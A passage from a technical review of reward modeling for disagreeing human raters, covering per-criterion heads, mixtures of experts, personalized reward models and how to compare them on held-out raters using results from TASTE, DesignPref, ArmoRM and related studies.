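A distinct expert can still be harmful. *MiCRo* warns that heads trained without supervision may learn malicious preferences as well as benign ones. It suggests testing each head on safety datasets and removing any that gives the rejected responses unusually high scores. In a mixture that averages scores, a harmful expert with a small weight might have little effect on a single policy. But if the gate can give all the weight to one user's preferred expert, a harmful expert could determine every response that user sees.

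## Train one head per criterion

With per-criterion heads, developers name the qualities to score before training, whereas with a mixture they have to work out afterward what each expert prefers. Developers who use per-criterion heads assume that raters largely agree on how accurate or how brief an answer is, but choose different answers because they weigh these qualities differently.

### When the heads help

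Suppose Ana and Ben both give answer A 5 points for accuracy and 2 for brevity, and give answer B 3 points for accuracy and 4 for brevity. Ana puts 80% of the weight on accuracy and 20% on brevity, which gives 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 4.4 for A and 3.2 for B, so Ana picks A. Ben puts 30% on accuracy and 70% on brevity, which gives 2.9 for A and 3.7 for B, so Ben picks B. One accuracy head and one brevity head can predict both choices if the developers know each rater's weights.

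Now suppose Ben has the same weights as Ana but thinks A contains a serious mistake, so he gives A 3 for accuracy and B 5. An accuracy head trained on both raters' scores learns the average, which is 4 for each answer. B still leads on brevity, so the heads favor B whenever brevity has a positive weight. Weights fitted to Ana's choices could reproduce her preference for A only by giving brevity a negative weight, which would wrongly suggest that she dislikes it. Separate heads don't help with this disagreement, but checking whether A contains the mistake would.

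### Testing the assumption

Developers can test whether different weights cause the disagreement by having raters judge the same outputs both overall and on each criterion. If they do, raters should agree much more often on the criteria than overall. Developers can then predict each rater's overall choices from that rater's own criterion scores, and check whether the fitted weights differ between raters by more than chance. Only pairs that involve a trade-off help to estimate the weights, because a rater who finds A both more accurate and briefer will pick A whatever the weights.

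*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) took both steps with 21 AI judges. The judges compared about 50,000 pairs of responses overall and on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Seven people also judged a small set of cases. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students compared 60 pairs of AI-written short stories on five criteria, such as empathy and engagement, and then overall. The table shows how often two judges or raters agreed.

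| Who judged what | Agreement within criteria | Agreement overall |
|---|---|---|
| 21 AI judges, all pairs | 88.2% | 74.0% |
| Seven people, 21 selected cases | 92.8% | 57.6% |
| Seven people, 60 story pairs | 54.2% | 51.9% |

The second row fits the assumption very well, partly because of how the researchers selected cases. They chose cases on which AI judges had disagreed overall, and asked people about only two or three attributes in each.

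AI judges also disagree more on some important attributes than the averages show. When two judges picked different winners, they agreed 91.5% of the time on which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time on which was more factually accurate. Many of those disputes would therefore be like the one where Ana and Ben disagree about accuracy itself.

In the second step, the AI judges' weights differed. Weights fitted to two halves of one judge's data matched closely, with corrected reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.99, while the correlation between different judges' weights averaged 0.61. The average was 0.58 when Cao and colleagues fitted every judge's weights to the same attribute judgments, so differences in how the judges saw the responses can't explain why the weights differed. But the weights probably explain only part of the judges' disagreement. When two judges shared at least 20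 attribute judgments and agreed on all of them, they still picked different winners 14.5% of the time, compared with 26% across all pairs. Part of that drop may be because pairs without any conflict are easier to judge.

The story study fails the first step. It attributes the disagreement to different weights, and its fits suggest that two students relied mainly on engagement and authenticity while two others spread their weights more evenly, but each fit estimates six numbers from only 60 choices. Different weights also can't explain why two students agreed only 53% of the time on which story was more engaging. Heads trained on these labels would mostly learn the average of conflicting opinions.

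For six of the seven students, at least one criterion matched the overall choice fairly closely (a kappa of 0.47 to 0.83). That criterion may have mattered most to them, or they may have formed an overall impression that influenced their answers on the criteria. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) discusses the second possibility, known as a halo effect, as a familiar weakness of scoring by criteria. If the halo effect is strong, the per-criterion labels only repeat the overall vote.

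Concrete criteria are likely to work better. *On Interpretation and Measurement of Soft Attributes for Recommendation* (2021) asked people which films had more of a given quality, and found that many of the qualities they agreed on least, such as "entertaining" and "overrated", express personal preferences. Even "predictable" can depend on which plots a viewer has seen before. In *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024), three raters judged texts and agreed more often on specific qualities, such as readability and logic, than on which text was better. Scoring those qualities first also increased their agreement on the overall choice, so developers may be able to reduce some disagreement by changing the rating task.

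### Agreement by criterion in TASTE

The designers' rankings in TASTE give mixed results on the first step. In the aesthetics cohort, mean tau was 0.159 for overall preference but 0.103 to 0.147 for mood, visual hierarchy, color harmony and typography, the opposite of what the assumption predicts. In the descriptions cohort, tau was 0.163 overall. It was higher for spatial accuracy (0.182) and typography (0.224), as the assumption predicts, but lower for color accuracy (0.144).

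Most of these differences are too small to interpret. If the rankings were random, a mean tau over ten pairs of designers and 80 prompts would have a standard error of about 0.017, so the difference between two criteria would have a standard error of about 0.025. Only color harmony and the descriptions cohort's typography differ from their cohort's overall figure by more than twice that second standard error. With seven comparisons, even these two results are only suggestive.

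Each criterion also had its own 80 prompts, so the images for some criteria may have been harder to rank. The separate prompts also rule out the second step, because no designer ranked the same images both overall and on a criterion. Without those paired rankings, nobody can estimate how much weight a designer gives to typography. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their design prevents this kind of comparison. Their cycle test can't detect different weights either.

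The two typography criteria show the clearest contrast. Tau was 0.224 in the descriptions cohort, where designers judged whether the requested text was present and correctly spelled, and 0.119 in the aesthetics cohort, where designers judged the choice of font, spacing and alignment. The gap is over four standard errors and fits the advice to use concrete criteria, although the designers and prompts also differed between the cohorts. Zhu and colleagues recommend starting with specialized heads for the description criteria and treating the aesthetic ones as softer preferences, but they didn't compare separate heads with a single shared one.

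### How ArmoRM works

Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, trained ArmoRM in two stages. They started from an ordinary reward model with 8 billion parameters, froze it, and replaced its single output with 19, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. In the first stage, they fitted these outputs to the scores in eight datasets using least-squares linear regression, which they could run without a graphics processor.

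The second stage trains a gate that reads the prompt and gives each head a nonnegative weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The gate can give more weight to safety on a dangerous request and to correctness on a math problem. The response's final score is the weighted sum of its head scores. The researchers trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of ordinary comparisons.

Before combining the heads, they corrected for length, because most heads gave higher scores to longer responses. They subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each head's score, chosen so that the corrected score no longer correlated with verbosity. For example, if helpfulness scores rise by 0.6 for each point of verbosity, the penalty is 0.6 per point. A response that scores 4.0 for helpfulness and 4 for verbosity then drops to 1.6, while one that scores 3.5 and 2 drops to 2.3 and now ranks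 higher. The correction removes a bias toward padding, but it also penalizes responses that are longer because they contain more useful information.

ArmoRM doesn't model differences between raters, because its gate takes only the prompt as input. If Ana and Ben were equally common types of rater and their totals followed the Bradley-Terry model, 54% of votes would go to answer A. A gate trained on those votes would weight accuracy at 0.54, which suits neither of them.

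### Benchmark results since 2024

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, close to the 89.3 of a model with 340 billion parameters. The ordinary reward model it started from scored 83.6. We can't credit the heads alone for that gain, because ArmoRM was also trained on additional data.

Later that year, *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) made a fairer comparison by training the same 70-billion-parameter model on the same responses. The model scored 92.4 with five heads and 93.0 with a single helpfulness head. The difference is small, but the extra heads weren't necessary, and with a single head the developers didn't have to choose how to weight the five scores. Further training on comparisons raised the helpfulness model's score to 94.1, the highest at the time.

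In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that criterion heads trained alone are weak because scores for individual criteria are scarce. Training them together with an ordinary single-score head on the same underlying model raised their RewardBench score from 66.0 to 79.9 in one test with a 7-billion-parameter model. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way matched ArmoRM's average on the benchmark's four main categories (90.4) with 20,000 scored responses, compared with ArmoRM's 585,000.

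The single-score head improved too, from 64.2 to 71.0 in a test with a 2-billion-parameter model. A larger reward model scored policies trained on that head alone about as high as policies trained on all the heads together. Criterion labels can therefore be useful even if every rater weights the criteria the same way, and developers can discard the extra heads after training.

*VRM* (2026) returns to weights that depend on the prompt, and trains them partly on criterion scores. The training target for these weights favors the criteria on which the chosen response scored highest relative to other responses in the data. But if both responses are unusually accurate and the rater picks the briefer one, the target may still put most of the weight on accuracy, even though accuracy didn't affect the choice.

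Quan's DMoERM first sorts each prompt into one of five tasks, such as roleplay or text creation, and each task has its own experts for particular qualities. A small neural network then combines the experts' internal features into one score. On roleplay, accuracy on human preferences rose from 56% to 68% after Quan added the experts, though the last stage also used new preference data. Users can't adjust the balance between qualities because the network doesn't use a simple set of weights.

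None of these results tests whether heads capture disagreement between raters. RewardBench has one preferred response per pair. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues dropped the 10% of comparisons on which their raters disagreed most, and another 22% whose average preference rounded to zero. In Quan's data, two raters discussed each case until they agreed.

### Estimating each rater's weights

To represent Ana and Ben separately, developers can keep the heads fixed and fit a set of weights for each person:

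score for rater r = Σ w_r,k × s_k(output)

Here s_k is the score from head k and w_r,k is the weight that rater r gives it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) uses this form but learns the features from raters' choices instead of naming them, since people often can't explain what they like. For a new user, only the weights need fitting. Learned features don't require criterion labels, but a developer can't tell a user what each weight controls.

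The number of choices needed from each person is a practical limit. Cao and colleagues fitted new weights to AI judges' attribute judgments so the weighted results would match the labels in 17 datasets. With 32 labels per dataset, accuracy rose for two of the four judges tested and fell slightly for the other two. With 256 labels, it rose for all four, by 1.7 to 4.1 percentage points, and beat fine-tuning on the same labels. The 87 weights were fitted to datasets rather than people. With all the training labels available, using only the six most influential attributes kept 70% to 87% of the gain, so a short list of criteria may be enough.

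Developers can also use what they know about other raters. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) criticizes earlier methods for estimating each user's weights in isolation and ignoring how uncertain the estimates are. A system could instead start each new user at the average weights and adjust them only as evidence about that user accumulates. After two choices, Ben would still get nearly the same answers as everyone else.

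### What criterion labels cost

The TASTE designers earned about $90 an hour, and the five in the aesthetics cohort each spent about 16 hours on five sets of rankings. Each set therefore cost around $1,440 across the five designers. For the same money, the researchers could have collected overall preferences on another 80 prompts. Judging every criterion on the same images would save reading time and allow the two-step test, but could strengthen the halo effect.

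Yang and colleagues had practicing lawyers judge AI-written legal documents that the researchers had produced at three levels of quality. The lawyers took a median of 4.7 minutes to score one document against a written rubric, a list of criteria with points for each, and 1.9 minutes to compare two documents. Their comparisons favored the document of higher intended quality 67% of the time, and their rubric scores did so 54% of the time. On about three quarters of the individual criteria, documents of different quality got the same number of points.

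Much of the advantage of comparisons may come from length, because the better documents were nearly always longer. When the researchers rewrote the weaker documents to be longer than the better ones, the best documents won 44% of comparisons, down from 70%. Rubrics may still be worth the time if developers want to know whether raters are rewarding content or length.

Raters can compare outputs on one criterion at a time, so developers can use both comparisons and criteria. Each head can learn from the comparisons on its criterion with the usual Bradley-Terry loss. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts judged several aspects of images' appearance, both by comparing images and by rating them individually. The average correlation between two experts' rankings was 0.74 with comparisons and 0.62 with ratings.

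AI judges are cheaper than human raters. Quan used one to label every quality and kept only the labels that stayed the same when the two responses were swapped. But the heads learn the AI judge's view of each quality, and we can't tell from the labels whether people share it. AI judges also disagree with one another, even about explicit rubrics. In one example from *Judging the Judges* (2026), a rubric required the response to state that a child's refusal to donate bone marrow should not be overridden. The response argued that overriding it could be justified, yet one judge rated it too leniently. *Judging the Judges* attributes such disagreements to how strictly each judge applies the rubric, not to ambiguous wording.

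### Overlapping and missing criteria

Raters' scores on different criteria often move together. In HelpSteer2, the difference between two responses' helpfulness scores correlates at 0.90 with the overall preference, so a helpfulness head is almost an overall score. In their study of diverging preferences, Zhang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that judgments of correctness almost always match judgments of overall quality.

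When two heads nearly always agree, developers can't estimate their separate weights. Weights of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.1 on correctness would predict the same choices as 0.1 and 0.7. The difference may matter in policy training, because the policy can find responses that sound helpful but are wrong. Developers should therefore collect some pairs where the two qualities conflict, or merge the heads.

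Missing criteria are harder to notice. Zhu and colleagues list several that designers care about but TASTE leaves out, including legibility for people with poor eyesight and consistency with a brand. A designer who rejects a poster for its poor contrast may appear to put a high weight on color harmony. Even with 87 attributes, Cao and colleagues predicted only 82% of the AI judges' overall choices. Developers can check for missing criteria by training an ordinary overall head on the same data. If it predicts new choices better than the weighted criteria do, the list is probably incomplete or a weighted sum is too simple. Developers can keep the overall head as an extra criterion, although its meaning will be less clear than that of the others.

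### Who sets the weights

If one policy will serve everyone, separate heads may add little to its quality. When raters share the same criterion scores, their average reward equals the reward computed with their average weights. For Ana and Ben, those weights are 0.55 on accuracy and 0.45 on brevity, and an ordinary single-score model could learn the same function. Separate heads do let people see the weights and change them without retraining the reward model.

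Someone then has to choose the weights. When a gate is trained on pooled comparisons, as in ArmoRM, the raters' comparisons determine them. Zhu and colleagues leave the choice to whoever deploys the model, who might, for example, put more weight on typography for posters. Users could also set some of the weights themselves.

Weights are also meaningful only if the heads use comparable scales. If brevity scores typically differ by 2 points between answers and accuracy scores by 1, equal weights give brevity twice as much influence. Before asking anyone to choose weights, developers should rescale the heads so that typical differences are about the same size.

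## Compare the designs on held-out raters

Developers can compare designs by how well each one predicts choices left out of training. Some of those choices should come from raters who contributed no training data, because a model that predicts its training raters' choices well may still predict a new user's choices poorly.

### Setting up a fair comparison

Every design should start from the same base model, learn from the same votes and be tuned with equal effort, because tuning can matter more than the design. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) splits each rater's reward function into a part that everyone shares and a personal part. This model predicted 67% of new choices, while LoRe, an earlier method that gives each rater a weighted blend of shared reward functions, predicted 61% on the same data. LoRe had reached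 99.5% on its training data, so it had mostly memorized them. Removing the personal part of the first model left its accuracy unchanged, so personalization can't explain the six-point gap.

The designs should also have similar numbers of parameters. As with *PrefMoE*, an ensemble of four aggregate models is a fairer baseline for a mixture of four experts than a single scoring function is.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, divide the data by both prompt and rater:

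| | Training raters | New raters |
|---|---|---|
| Training prompts | Fit the model | Adapt the model to each new rater |
| New prompts | Test on new prompts | Test on new prompts and new raters |

All comparisons from one prompt belong in the same row. Otherwise a model can memorize which response raters usually prefer and repeat that judgment at test time.

A rater-specific design needs some labels from each new rater, and developers should state how many. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) uses 40 people who compared summaries of Reddit posts. It trains the model on half of them, then gives it 50 labels from each of the others. Developers can repeat the test with 0, 5, 10 and 50 labels and look at the result for the number their users would provide.

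The test set has to be large if the expected gain is small. If two designs make different predictions on 15% of choices, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of √(0.15/n) for n independent choices. Detecting a gain of one percentage point then takes about 6,000 test choices, or 100 from each of 60 raters. Choices by the same rater aren't fully independent, so the real requirement is higher.

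### Controls for rater information

Developers can measure how much of a mixture's advantage comes from knowing the rater by training a second mixture on shuffled rater identities. As in the permutation test, they shuffle the rater codes within each comparison, then train as usual. They also shuffle the codes on the labels used to adapt to new raters, but keep the real codes on the test choices. Any gain the shuffled mixture still has over the aggregate model comes from extra capacity or averaging. Only the further gain from the real codes is evidence of lasting differences between raters.

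This control needs several raters per comparison. Each PRISM conversation has only one participant, so swapping codes also swaps the topics attached to them. *Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) measured how misleading that can be. Its model sorted news articles into categories using six articles from the user's history. The problem is the same, although this is not a preference task.

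| What the user's own history was compared with | Apparent benefit |
|---|---|
| A random user's history | 10.1 points |
| No history, removed only at test time | 4.8 points |
| A similar user's history | 3.6 points |
| A model trained without any history | 2.3 points |

Swapping in a random rater's history exaggerated the benefit because the replacement was usually about other subjects. Removing the history at test time also exaggerated it, because the model had learned to rely on it. The fairest baselines are therefore a model trained without rater information and a swap between raters who judged similar prompts. In a separate experiment, a user's own history beat a similar user's by 3.2 points for users in the training data and by 0.65 points for new users, though the 0.65-point difference could be chance.

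Developers also need to check that their method can find personal preferences when they exist, because otherwise its failure to find any isn't evidence that there are none. Eldagla and colleagues did this by dividing PRISM participants into two groups and planting opposite artificial preferences in their data. With about 15 pairs per person, reward functions fitted to each person predicted 88% of choices, and a single shared one predicted 57%.

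### What each measure rewards

In the earlier example of two factions, 70% of raters prefer long answers and 30% prefer short ones. Everyone follows their faction's taste 90% of the time, so the pooled vote is 66:34. The table compares three models that have learned everything their design allows. The second predicts 78% for the long answer because it learned from the majority choices of panels of five.

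| Measure | Aggregate, soft labels | Aggregate, majority labels | Mixture that knows each rater's faction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the more popular answer | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| Predicts each rater's choice | 66% | 66% | 90% |
| Log loss on each rater's choice | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.33 |
| Error in the predicted vote share | 0 points | 12 points | 0 points |
| Predicts the smaller faction's choices | 10% | 10% | 90% |

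Majority accuracy, in the first row, favors the aggregate model because it counts a correct prediction for a minority rater as a mistake. The mixture predicts that 30% of raters will prefer short answers, and all of those predictions conflict with the majority. Averaging the mixture's predictions over raters would raise its score to 100%, the same as the aggregate model's. In practice the mixture would probably do slightly worse, since each of its experts learns from fewer labels. The majority also depends on which raters the developers hired. Jha estimates an 86% chance that the order of a ten-chatbot leaderboard would change if MultiPref's expert raters replaced its crowdworkers.

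Log loss on each rater's choices measures how well a model predicts both what that rater prefers and how consistently they choose it. Developers should average the loss within each rater first, then across raters, so that the raters who made the most choices don't dominate. A lower loss may also mean that the model has learned which raters are careless, so accuracy is worth reporting too.

Scoring models on calibration to vote shares favors soft labels over majority labels, but it can't distinguish a good aggregate model from a good mixture. This metric suits a project that will train one policy on the pooled vote.

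Worst-group accuracy is the only measure here based solely on the people a model serves worst, but it is also the noisiest. If a model is right 65% of the time for each of ten groups, and each group has 100 test labels, the lowest of the ten scores will be about 58% on average. Developers should choose the groups before seeing any results and use the same ones for every design.

The quality of the resulting policy matters most but takes the most work to measure. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) uses a test that takes less work, in which each reward model selects the highest-scoring response from the same 64 candidates. This removes differences that come from policy training. Someone still has to judge the selected responses, and AI judges are a poor substitute for the user. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026), trained reward models and the stronger AI judges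 reached a correlation of only about 0.3 with human ratings of personalized responses. Jha's three AI judges reversed their verdicts on 24% to 45% of comparisons when the order of the two responses was swapped.

### TASTE's ceilings and its best model

Zhu and colleagues measured how often their *TASTE* models picked the image that most of the five designers preferred, and compared the results with two ceilings. The first, 0.741, is meant to be one designer's accuracy in predicting the panel. The second, 0.767, is the accuracy of a hypothetical oracle that is right on every 5:0 and 4:1 pair and guesses on 3:2 splits.

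| | All pairs | 5:0 | 4:1 | 3:2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of pairs | 100% | 17.3% | 36.1% | 46.6% |
| Best model that scores each image separately | 0.583 | 0.677 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
| Best model overall | 0.611 | 0.653 | 0.600 | 0.602 |
| One-designer ceiling | 0.741 | 1.000 | 0.800 | 0.600 |
| Oracle that guesses on 3:2 splits | 0.767 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The best model overall takes both images as input together instead of scoring each one. This lets it apply rules such as "A wins because its text is legible and B's isn't", but it doesn't produce the separate score for each image that standard policy training needs. Most of its gain came from the 3:2 splits. These results come from the same validation data Zhu and colleagues used to compare their models, so 0.611 may be slightly too high.

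The one-designer ceiling is too high. Zhu and colleagues describe it as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but their formula includes the designer's own vote in the majority. When the five designers split 3:2, the other four are tied 2:2 if the designer voted with the majority, and 3:1 against the designer otherwise. If ties count as half, agreement on these pairs is 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the overall ceiling falls to about 0.60. The model has a slightly different target, the majority of all five, but its score may be much closer to a typical designer's than the published 13-point gap suggests.

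*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* notes that a model that doesn't know the rater can do no better than always pick the more popular output. The same 0.741 can therefore also serve as a limit on the share of individual choices an aggregate model can predict, but it is too high because small panels exaggerate majorities. If designers voted at random, the same formula would give 0.688, though nobody could predict more than half of their choices. A better estimate uses how often two designers agree, which is 57.6% in *TASTE*. For designers in general, this puts the limit between 57.6%, if they were either unanimous or evenly divided on each pair of outputs, and 69.5%, if they split in the same proportion on every pair.

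The second ceiling isn't a strict limit either, because a model can do better than guess on 3:2 splits, and the best one did.

The best model was wrong on about 35% of the pairs that all five designers agreed on. A mixture of experts can't correct those errors by modeling disagreement, because the designers didn't disagree. A better image encoder or more training data would probably help more.

Zhu and colleagues didn't train a mixture or a model of any individual designer, so their results don't test their advice against mixtures. The dataset could support part of that test. Each designer in the aesthetics cohort compared 2,400 pairs of images across the five criteria, which is enough to fit a personal model and compare it with an aggregate model and a shuffled control on new prompts. But with five designers per cohort, the dataset couldn't show much about new raters.

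### Personal models in DesignPref

*DesignPref* (Peng, Bigham and Wu, 2025) compared personal and aggregate models. Twenty professional designers each judged the same 600 pairs of mobile app screens generated by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose the better screen in each pair, with no option for a tie, and said whether it was better or much better. On average, two designers agreed on the better screen 62.4% of the time.

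The researchers fine-tuned UIClip, a model that scores screenshots, on 360 pairs and tested it on 120 others. No screen appeared in both sets. They also gave GPT-5 the eight most similar training pairs as examples, with either labels from the designer whose choice it was predicting or the average of all 20 designers' labels. The table shows how often each model predicted an individual designer's choice.

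| Labels | UIClip | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Pooled, 360 labels | 56.7% | not tested |
| Pooled, 7,200 labels | 57.5% | 57.6% |
| The designer's own 360 labels | 60.2% | 58.9% |

Three other AI models also did better with a designer's own labels as examples, by 0.4 to 1.4 points. The personal models won with a twentieth of the data, as Peng and colleagues emphasize, but the pooled model trained on no more screens than a personal one, because its 7,200 labels are 20 votes on each of the same 360 pairs. Extra votes make each soft label more precise but don't give the model new layouts to learn from.

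The 2.7-point gap between the personal and pooled versions of UIClip is also uncertain. Peng and colleagues give no error bars. The 2,400 test labels cover only 120 pairs from about 20 prompts, and even if the labels were independent, the gap would have a standard error of 1.1 points if the two models differed on 30% of predictions. Another result suggests that the noise could be larger. When the personal models ignored the strength of each preference, their accuracy fell by 2.9 points to 57.2%, although using strength only widens the required score gap by 10% when a designer called one screen much better. If such a small change can affect accuracy that much, ordinary variation between training runs might account for much of the advantage over pooling.

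None of the models reached the accuracy limit for an aggregate model, which is between 62.4% and 75% by the method used for *TASTE*. A randomly chosen colleague's choices would have predicted a designer's choices better than any of the models did. The pooled version of UIClip was wrong on 42.5% of choices. Disagreement among designers makes about 25 to 38 of those points unavoidable for any aggregate model, so only about 5 to 17 points come from failing to predict which screen most designers prefer. Peng and colleagues didn't test the models on new designers or check whether a model fitted to one designer would predict another equally well. No designer judged a pair twice under the same conditions, so nobody knows how predictable a single designer is.

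### Vote shares and individual labels in one contest

*LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 Learning with Disagreements shared task, which scored the same systems on both vote shares and individual labels. Few other evaluations use both measures, though this one had systems classify texts rather than compare AI outputs. Fifteen teams submitted predictions for four text datasets. The table shows the lowest error on individual labels, next to the error of a baseline that always predicts the most frequent label. For the sarcasm and paraphrase datasets, which use rating scales, the error is the average distance between the predicted score and the rater's score, as a share of the scale.

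| Dataset | Raters | Best system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irony | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Paraphrase | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |

The gains are largest where the same four people labeled every text. The top three systems there also used the raters' written explanations, so knowing who the rater was explains only part of the gains. On irony detection, which had hundreds of raters, only the winning team did significantly better than the baseline.

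The three highest-ranked systems for vote shares all predicted each rater's label first and then counted the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, built one of them by showing a language model examples of each rater's earlier labels. These rankings suggest that a rater-specific model can also produce good soft labels. But on irony, PromotionGo tied for first on vote shares by combining several models trained on the pooled labels, without using any information about the raters.

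In the tasks on irony and on whether one sentence implies another, the contest scored predicted vote shares by Manhattan distance, the sum of the absolute errors across labels. With small panels, this measure slightly favors exaggerated predictions. If 70% of people would call a text ironic and five of them vote, predicting 70% gives an average distance of 0.35, while predicting 80% gives 0.33, because absolute error is lowest on average at the median panel's split, which is 4:1. Squared error and log loss are lowest on average at the true share, so they are safer for comparing reward models.

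Every rater in the test data also appeared in the training data. Leonardelli and colleagues acknowledge that the contest therefore did not measure performance on new raters.

### Reward models tested on real people

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark built from the choices of 131 users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, and 723 PRISM participants. Half of these people appear only in the test set. The researchers kept pairs on which five AI judges disagreed. This should favor personalized models because it removes many pairs with an obvious winner.

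They tested three such models. PAL represents each person as a blend of a few shared preference patterns, much like a mixture of experts. VPL infers a hidden description of the person from their earlier choices, and GPO takes those choices directly as input. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports results on the same benchmark for an ordinary fine-tuned reward model. All figures below are for 8-billion-parameter versions.

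| Model | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| VPL | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| GPO | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| Pooled reward model | 67.2% | 63.3% |

The pooled model won by at least five points on both datasets, but Ryan and colleagues trained it on all the data outside the test questions, more than the personalized models had. They also found that showing a 70-billion-parameter AI judge examples selected from a person's eight or so earlier choices raised its accuracy from 56.7% to 62.0% on Chatbot Arena and from 54.4% to 57.8% on PRISM. They didn't try examples from a different person, which might have helped just as much by showing what the task involves.

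Eldagla and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by fitting one model and then switching off its personal part. They used PRISM and 200 raters from Community Alignment, a collection of preferences from people in five countries. On Community Alignment, where a typical rater had 225 pairs, switching off the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 points. The personal part was no more useful for the 37 raters with at least 250 pairs. In both datasets, a reward function fitted to someone else predicted a rater's choices about as well as the rater's own.

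They then fitted the model to 140 of the Community Alignment raters and adapted it to the other 60:

| Labels from each new rater | Shared part only | With personal part | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 66.6% | 65.4% | −1.2 ± 1.3 |
| 10 | 66.6% | 65.5% | −1.1 ± 1.0 |
| 25 | 66.6% | 66.3% | −0.3 ± 0.4 |
| 50 | 66.6% | 66.1% | −0.5 ± 0.3 |

Adapting to the new raters never helped. This is the strongest evidence here for an aggregate model, but it covers only preferences that can be expressed as a weighted sum of one existing reward model's internal features. That reward model was trained on pooled preferences, so it may have discarded features on which people differ. The planted preferences were also strong, and weaker ones could have gone undetected.

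The same researchers found an error that had made LoRe look far better than it was. Its published code wrote each rejected response as a list with brackets and quotation marks, so a model could identify the rejected response from its punctuation. Fixing this cut accuracy from about 98% to 59%. Raters often contradict themselves, so a model without such clues should not reach 98% when predicting their preferences. Zhu and colleagues similarly say they would suspect a leak in any result above 0.78 on *TASTE*.

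### Why the results differ

Shenfeld and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from Eldagla and colleagues on PRISM, mostly because their data differed. PRISM's participants rated different prompts, so Shenfeld and colleagues added labels from language models simulating users, 50 for each prompt. With fewer than ten labels from a new simulated user, their personalized model beat a pooled one by 10% to 15% on AUROC. The preferences simulated by a language model with an assigned persona are likely to be simpler and more consistent than a person's. *MiCRo*'s gains have a similar limitation, because its conflicting labels come from scores on different criteria rather than from identified people.

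Shenfeld and colleagues also tested their method on 28 volunteers. After making 15 choices each, the volunteers preferred responses tailored to them over GPT-4o's ordinary responses 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). Such evidence of what real people think of the final outputs is rare. But comparing tailored responses with ordinary ones doesn't isolate the effect of personalization, because the tailoring might have made changes that nearly everyone liked, such as adding detail. Also showing volunteers responses tailored to someone else would separate the effect of personalization from that of general improvements.

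The choice of measure matters more for *TASTE* and *DesignPref*. In *TASTE*, Zhu and colleagues scored agreement with the majority, which a personal model can't improve by learning a minority designer's taste. In *DesignPref*, Peng and colleagues scored agreement with each designer's own choices. The results are also compatible, because designers can have stable personal tastes without falling into groups that share them. Peng and colleagues consider 20 designers too few to look for such groups, so *DesignPref* is evidence for personal models but not for a mixture with a few experts.

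The main problem with Ryan and colleagues' comparison is that the pooled model was trained on more data, which could account for its lead. A fair test would train PAL, VPL and GPO on the same pairs. The result is still useful to developers, since ordinary preference data without rater codes are much easier to obtain than long histories from individual users.

The shared task's gains may come partly from learning how raters use a scale. One of the four paraphrase raters tended to give positive scores, and a system that learns this habit can predict that rater better. Learning it would not improve a reward model's predictions, because they depend only on the difference between two scores.

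The disagreement between *DesignPref* and Eldagla and colleagues is harder to resolve. Both used real people and scored individual choices by known raters. Visual taste may be more personal than taste in chatbot answers, or the *DesignPref* advantage may be noise. Running Eldagla and colleagues' test on the *DesignPref* labels, first with the personal part switched off and then with another designer's personal part in its place, would help decide between these explanations.
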